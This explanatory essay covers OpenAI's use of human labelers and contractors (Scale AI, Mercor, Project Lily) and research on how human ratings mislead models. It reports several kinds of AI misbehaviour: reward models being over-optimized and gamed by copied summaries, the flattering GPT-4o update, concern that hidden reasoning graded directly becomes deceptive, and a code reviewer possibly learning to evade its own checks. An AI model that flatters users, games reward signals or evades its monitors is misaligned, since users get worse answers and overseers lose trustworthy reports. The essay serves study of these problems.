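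In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, indicated at a conference in Paris that OpenAI would keep buying from Scale. "We don't want to ice the ecosystem," she said (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Days later a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale.

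In *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide for reasoning models and for agents that carry out tasks. This reason was unrelated to Meta. OpenAI was already winding down the relationship, and Scale met only a small fraction of its data needs.

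This account is plausible. Friar had said in Paris that smarter models require "real expertise", and Nolan mentioned reports of an earlier pullback before the spokesperson confirmed one. But OpenAI had an obvious second motive, because a labeling company learns what its clients are trying to teach their models, and a competitor now owned almost half of this one. Google also reportedly planned to leave. The Meta deal may have turned a gradual reduction into a complete break, and Friar may not have known or may not have wanted to announce it.

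Scale had also been recruiting nurses and people with doctorates, so it differed from its rivals only in degree. A person familiar with the matter told Metz that OpenAI was increasingly using newer vendors such as Mercor. Mercor, founded in 2023, began with AI tools for recruiting and now finds lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to train and test models.

The Information reported, citing a financial document, that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. The Chinese summary, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main clients. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. By comparison, Sama's workers took home at most a sixth of what OpenAI paid for their time, though that figure was after tax.

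### Project Lily

General labeling continued after the turn to experts. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the name Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who worked on them.

The reviewers check whether ChatGPT did what the user asked. They also look for condescension, emojis, stock AI phrasing and sycophancy. Sycophancy has been a sensitive issue for OpenAI since it had to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. ChatGPT also must not pretend to be human. It may write that it found some information, but a reply beginning "as a chef, I like to" breaks the rules, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).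 Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy.

One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and contradicted each other. The job paid more than $50 an hour, over three times the $15 that NBC News reported in 2023, yet it doesn't seem to require a professional background. So OpenAI's hiring of doctors and bankers doesn't fully explain the rise in pay.

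Lily's reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs a model called Privacy Filter over the conversations to remove personal information. OpenAI says the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers may also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes past uses of the chatbot and a likely location. A few such details can identify a person even without a name.

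404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer, but pointed to a help page after publication. OpenAI's help material says that authorized staff and "trusted service providers" may access content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which OpenAI updated in March 2026, says that ChatGPT trains on conversations by default. Users who looked for this information could find it, but the reviewer who spoke to Cox doubted that users imagine a contractor analyzing what they write, and many of them tell ChatGPT things they would tell a therapist.

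Two users filed a proposed class action, apparently on September 16, two days after the report. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI's help pages and opt-out setting will probably be central to its defense. Under EU law, Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the recipient cannot identify them. Removing usernames would not satisfy that duty, though a court might still decide that OpenAI's notices are enough.

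### Contractors who use AI

Some of the people OpenAI pays for human judgment have used a chatbot to do the work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects. Some of these projects can include more than 10,000 people, according to an internal document. All three contractors said the rules forbade using AI, and two knew of people who had been dismissed for it. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

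The rule is consistent with OpenAI giving trainers AI help, such as CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code, because OpenAI then knows which judgments had help and can measure the effect. If a contractor secretly pastes in a chatbot's opinion, OpenAI pays for a human rating but trains on a machine's, including whatever faults the ratings were supposed to correct.

Catching contractors who use AI is difficult. Under the instructions, reviewers may not use AI detectors, which are described as unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Signs include repetitive wording, too many dashes and very fast completion. Reviewers also may not tell contractors why they suspect them, so that others can't learn to hide their AI use. This secrecy makes sense for enforcement, but it leaves an innocent contractor with a stiff prose style little to argue against. Mercor, which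 employed two of the three, told Cox that it removes people once it has confirmed that they used AI, but its error rate is unknown.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for "various AI companies", admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Cox did not tie the bad ratings to an OpenAI project.

The same contractor doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of others rating too, and arithmetic mostly supports this. Suppose 73% of honest labelers prefer answer A to answer B, and one labeler in ten always reports the opposite of what they think. The share of votes for A falls to about 68% (0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27%), so the reward model would still learn to score A higher, but by a smaller margin. If one of five expert trainers on a project did the same, the share would fall to about 64%. A small expert project is therefore more exposed to one bad labeler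 than a big general one, unless somebody checks the work.

### High pay, uncertain work

Specialists now earn hourly rates of $150 or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), which covers several vendors and clients. It describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, all of whom the platforms can drop easily. OpenAI has paid at that level for Project Mercury, but a high hourly rate may not lead to a high annual income if the project ends after three weeks.

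In August 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. The average covers all of Mercor's clients, and individual contractors differ widely, but for many of them the work is probably a side job or irregular.

Their vendor, Mercor, is also at risk. 茄子 reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, and that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach that March. Some researchers also expect simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, to replace some of the human feedback. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs these environments.

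## Where human ratings mislead a model, and what OpenAI has added

Honest, well-paid labelers can still teach a model the wrong thing. They judge what they can see in the time they have, and training rewards the answers they rate highly, including answers with faults they overlooked.

### Copied summaries and invented bugs

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers at Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, producing about 60,000 labels for each kind of text. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Yet labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

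A cruder form of copying, taking the first three sentences of the original text, did even better. Labelers preferred it to the trained model's summary 55% of the time for posts and 60% for articles.

The labelers' instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, which favored copied sentences because these are usually true. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found no unsupported statements in 26 and 29 of the copying model's, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human summaries. But they suspected that some labelers looked mainly for copying because it was quick to check. The researchers agreed with Scale's labelers on the best Reddit summary only 46% of the time, and with each other about 60%. Labels also went into training as they arrived, so by the time anyone noticed a careless labeler, the model might already have learned from that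 person's bad labels.

OpenAI first responded by developing closer contact with labelers in its next summarization project. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarize short passages of a book and then summarize the summaries, so that labelers could judge each step without reading the whole book.

OpenAI also began giving labelers a model that points out flaws. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, 2022) showed that people found many more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's criticism. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family.

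To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the code, knowing what a good critique should mention. Their ratings trained a reward model, and CriticGPT learned from its scores, much as ChatGPT had. The inserted bugs gave contractors something to check the critiques against. Without them, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unedited code did much worse.

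CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without its help. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unaided contractor's 63% of the time. They preferred critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help to unaided ones 60% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) described the second result as people with help "outperforming" those without, but it measures which critique raters preferred, not how many bugs people caught.

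CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique and deleted the bad comments reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, but still more than contractors working without it. Longer critiques tend to catch more real bugs but also include more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. A convincing false alarm could lead a labeler to mark down a correct answer.

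OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Contractors then reviewed answers it had flagged, using its critiques, and in 24% of these reviews they found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only flagged answers, but they suggest that the original labelers missed many errors.

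On difficult contest problems, however, critiques did not significantly help contractors tell a correct program from a faulty one. That is a serious limitation because labelers need the most help on the hardest tasks.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Even if labelers judge perfectly, a reward model only approximates their judgment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimizes a model too heavily against that approximation. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large InstructGPT reward model in place of labelers. They trained small reward models on its choices, optimized GPT-3 models against the small reward models, and used the large one to measure true quality.

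They also measured how far each model had moved from its starting point. The quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, built from the same ratio as InstructGPT's penalty:

KL = average of log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) over the new model's answers, and d = √KL

Here p(y) refers to the optimized model and p₀(y) to the starting model. If the two behave identically, d is 0.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In this case KL depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that true quality R followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

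R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The number α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True quality R |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
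| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at d = α/2β = 2, or about 150 answers. With more to choose from, the reward model increasingly picks answers that it overrates. Its score keeps rising, so a researcher who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

With more comparison data, quality peaks higher and starts to decline later. If extra data lowered β to 0.2 in this example, quality would peak at 1.25, with about 1,400 answers. In the experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved the result, but training four times on the same ones did not.

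Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that training allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%, and only if K grows too. The formula closely fit the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. If it also holds for human labels, OpenAI gains little by buying many more of the same kind.

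The KL penalty in InstructGPT's training is a partial defense. In Gao's reinforcement learning experiments, it worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not improve quality at a given distance, though this may depend on the training settings. Training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to these methods.

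In both Gao's and Aouad's experiments, another model supplied the labels, and the researchers treated those labels as correct, or as correct except for random noise. Human labelers can make the same mistakes as each other. More comparisons from Ziegler's labelers would probably have taught the model to copy more reliably.

### Thumbs up for flattery

ChatGPT's users, who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without pay, are a much larger source of ratings than any vendor. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update trained with users' clicks as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

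OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. OpenAI said that the clicks can favor agreeable answers and that, together with other changes, they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

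The tests missed the problem partly because one of them relied on user approval, which had also caused it. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, but a test of whether users like a model can't detect that it is pleasing them too much. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

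OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28 and finished about a day later. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when user data looks good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and let some users try models early. It did not promise to stop using the clicks, and its Human Data job ad that November still mentioned "product-embedded signals".

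OpenAI researchers have since looked for the same bias inside reward models. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write rubrics that would lead a second model to choose the same answers as a reward model. The rubrics turn the reward model's hidden preferences into readable criteria.

They did this for two reward models. One was trained on ratings from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubrics favored a confident tone and accepting the user's premise, and gave high weight to concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them. The other was trained on ratings from experts who knew OpenAI's policies, and its rubrics put more emphasis on accuracy and doing exactly what the user asked. The two groups had rated different prompts and answers, so the difference may not be entirely due to who the raters were. Still, Sodhi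 and colleagues concluded that training on the first group's preferences could amplify flattery, as in the GPT-4o episode.

Experts may reduce that risk, but choosing raters for their knowledge of OpenAI's policies also gives more weight to the company's idea of a good answer.

### Whose preferences count

OpenAI acknowledged this problem early. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not human values in general. In an outside study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to U.S. opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The answers of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans than its earlier models' answers were. The study doesn't establish the cause of this shift,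 which could be the labelers' opinions, their instructions or something else in training. Answering a multiple-choice poll also differs from how most people use ChatGPT.

After complaints about political bias, OpenAI released part of its instructions to labelers, whom it then called reviewers. OpenAI said in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that reviewers should not favor any political group and that it met with them weekly to answer questions. Fortune (2023) reported that the guidelines, dated July 2022, allowed ChatGPT to argue for using more fossil fuels. If a user wanted arguments for genocide or terrorist attacks, ChatGPT could describe those that historical people and movements had made, but not argue in its own voice. OpenAI also said it was working to share aggregate demographic data about reviewers, because their backgrounds could be another source of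 bias.

Publishing guidelines lets outsiders criticize them, but OpenAI still writes them. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set the rules. With OpenAI's funding, the Meaning Alignment Institute asked 500 Americans what should guide a chatbot on divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. Participants then helped identify which values were wisest. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) reports that 89.1% felt the process represented them well. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the resulting values would satisfy them. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI later formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products.

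The team's largest published study, *Collective alignment* (2025), surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with a third of the participants in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with those GPT-5 Thinking produced when told to apply the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

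OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. Its staff adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The 80% is a rough measure of public support for the Spec, because everyone had to read English and GPT-5 Thinking had itself learned from human preference data.

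*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same participants to record why people disagree. Participants rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and some of the criteria contradicted each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should leave out religious commentary, and another was that it should explain the Islamic context.

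In a follow-up with 982 people, raters preferred the answer with the higher rubric score only a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and acknowledged that it often reflects participants' dominant views. A single rubric can represent the majority fairly well while leaving out people who disagree with the majority.

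### Written rules in place of ratings

For safety training, OpenAI has replaced many ratings with written rules that a model applies. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe one method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They had found that labelers rating answers about self-harm favored those that gave a U.S. suicide hotline number, which is of little use to someone in another country. OpenAI would have had to collect new labels to correct this preference, which takes much longer than changing a written rule.

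The researchers first decide how the model should respond to each kind of request, for example with a brief refusal that does not judge the user. They break this down into simple statements, such as "the answer declines" and "the answer is judgmental". During reinforcement learning, a second model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is

total = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

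where r(x, y) is the score from an ordinary reward model and each w is a weight. Imagine that someone asks how to steal a car. Declining has a weight of 1 and judgmental language a weight of −1.5. One answer scores 0.6 with the reward model, certainly declines and is 80% likely to be judgmental, so its total is 0.6 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.4. A politer refusal scores only 0.3 with the reward model but has no judgmental language, so its total is 1.3 and training favors it.

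This removes the need for most human comparisons of safety answers. People still write the rules and the desired responses, and the researchers labeled about 500 answers by hand to tune the grading model. The weights come from synthetic comparisons built to follow the rules, and r(x, y) still depends on human comparisons of helpfulness. On a 100-point measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with answering harmless requests, the method scored 97.1 and training on human safety labels scored 91.7.

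Deliberative alignment goes further by teaching the rules to the model itself. OpenAI had mentioned plans for this in its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), a first draft of the Model Spec, which it also intended as a guide for labelers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Deliberative Alignment* with OpenAI's o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

The researchers start with prompts sorted by safety category and give a model each prompt with the relevant policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies and writes an answer. Another model, also given the policy, grades the results, and the researchers keep the good ones. They then delete the policy from the prompt and train a model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without having them in the prompt. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a grading model with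 the policy scores new answers. The researchers hide the reasoning from this grader, because rewarding reasoning directly could teach the model being trained to write deceptive reasoning.

No labeler writes or rates the answers or the reasoning in this process. OpenAI's staff still decide what the policy says, which prompts to include and which model does the grading. In Guan's tests, OpenAI's o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But a written policy leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI acknowledged in its public-input study that the Model Spec is "inherently underspecified" and that different models may interpret it differently. Human preferences can therefore still influence training through the grader, which may itself have learned from human ratings.

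### Supervising systems smarter than people

In July 2023 OpenAI formed its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. They argued that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. RLHF depends on labelers recognizing good answers. If no labeler can detect a mistake or deception in an answer, training rewards the answer. Adding labelers does not help if they all miss the same thing. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, who belonged to the team, wrote that typical people could already no longer consistently evaluate models' output without help.

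The best reply is that a supervisor doesn't have to be as capable as the system they supervise. Finding one fault in a program can be much easier than writing the program, and people can use other models to help them find faults. Splitting a book into passages and training CriticGPT both rely on this idea.

OpenAI's later code reviewer gives it some support. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wrote that CriticGPT had been unsuitable for practical deployment. The later reviewer can read a whole codebase and run programs. It found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. It commented on 36% of changes written entirely by the coding agent Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code.

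In the same work, the reviewer's performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code when the researchers reduced its computation. The test included only bugs that people had identified, so it did not measure how well the reviewer catches bugs that nobody noticed, which are the ones that worried the Superalignment team. The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues were watching for signs that it was learning to avoid its own checks. They had seen none so far but had no clean way to measure this.

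The Superalignment team also tested whether a strong model might learn what a weak supervisor means and ignore the supervisor's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model. GPT-4 did considerably better than its supervisor on standard language tasks. But when it had to predict which ChatGPT answer people would prefer, as a reward model must, it usually recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

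OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left, but the company still researches the problem. So far, the reply to the leaders' argument is most convincing for code, because a reviewer can run it. The reply is weaker for personal advice, where users may reward an answer that is bad for them, as the GPT-4o update showed.
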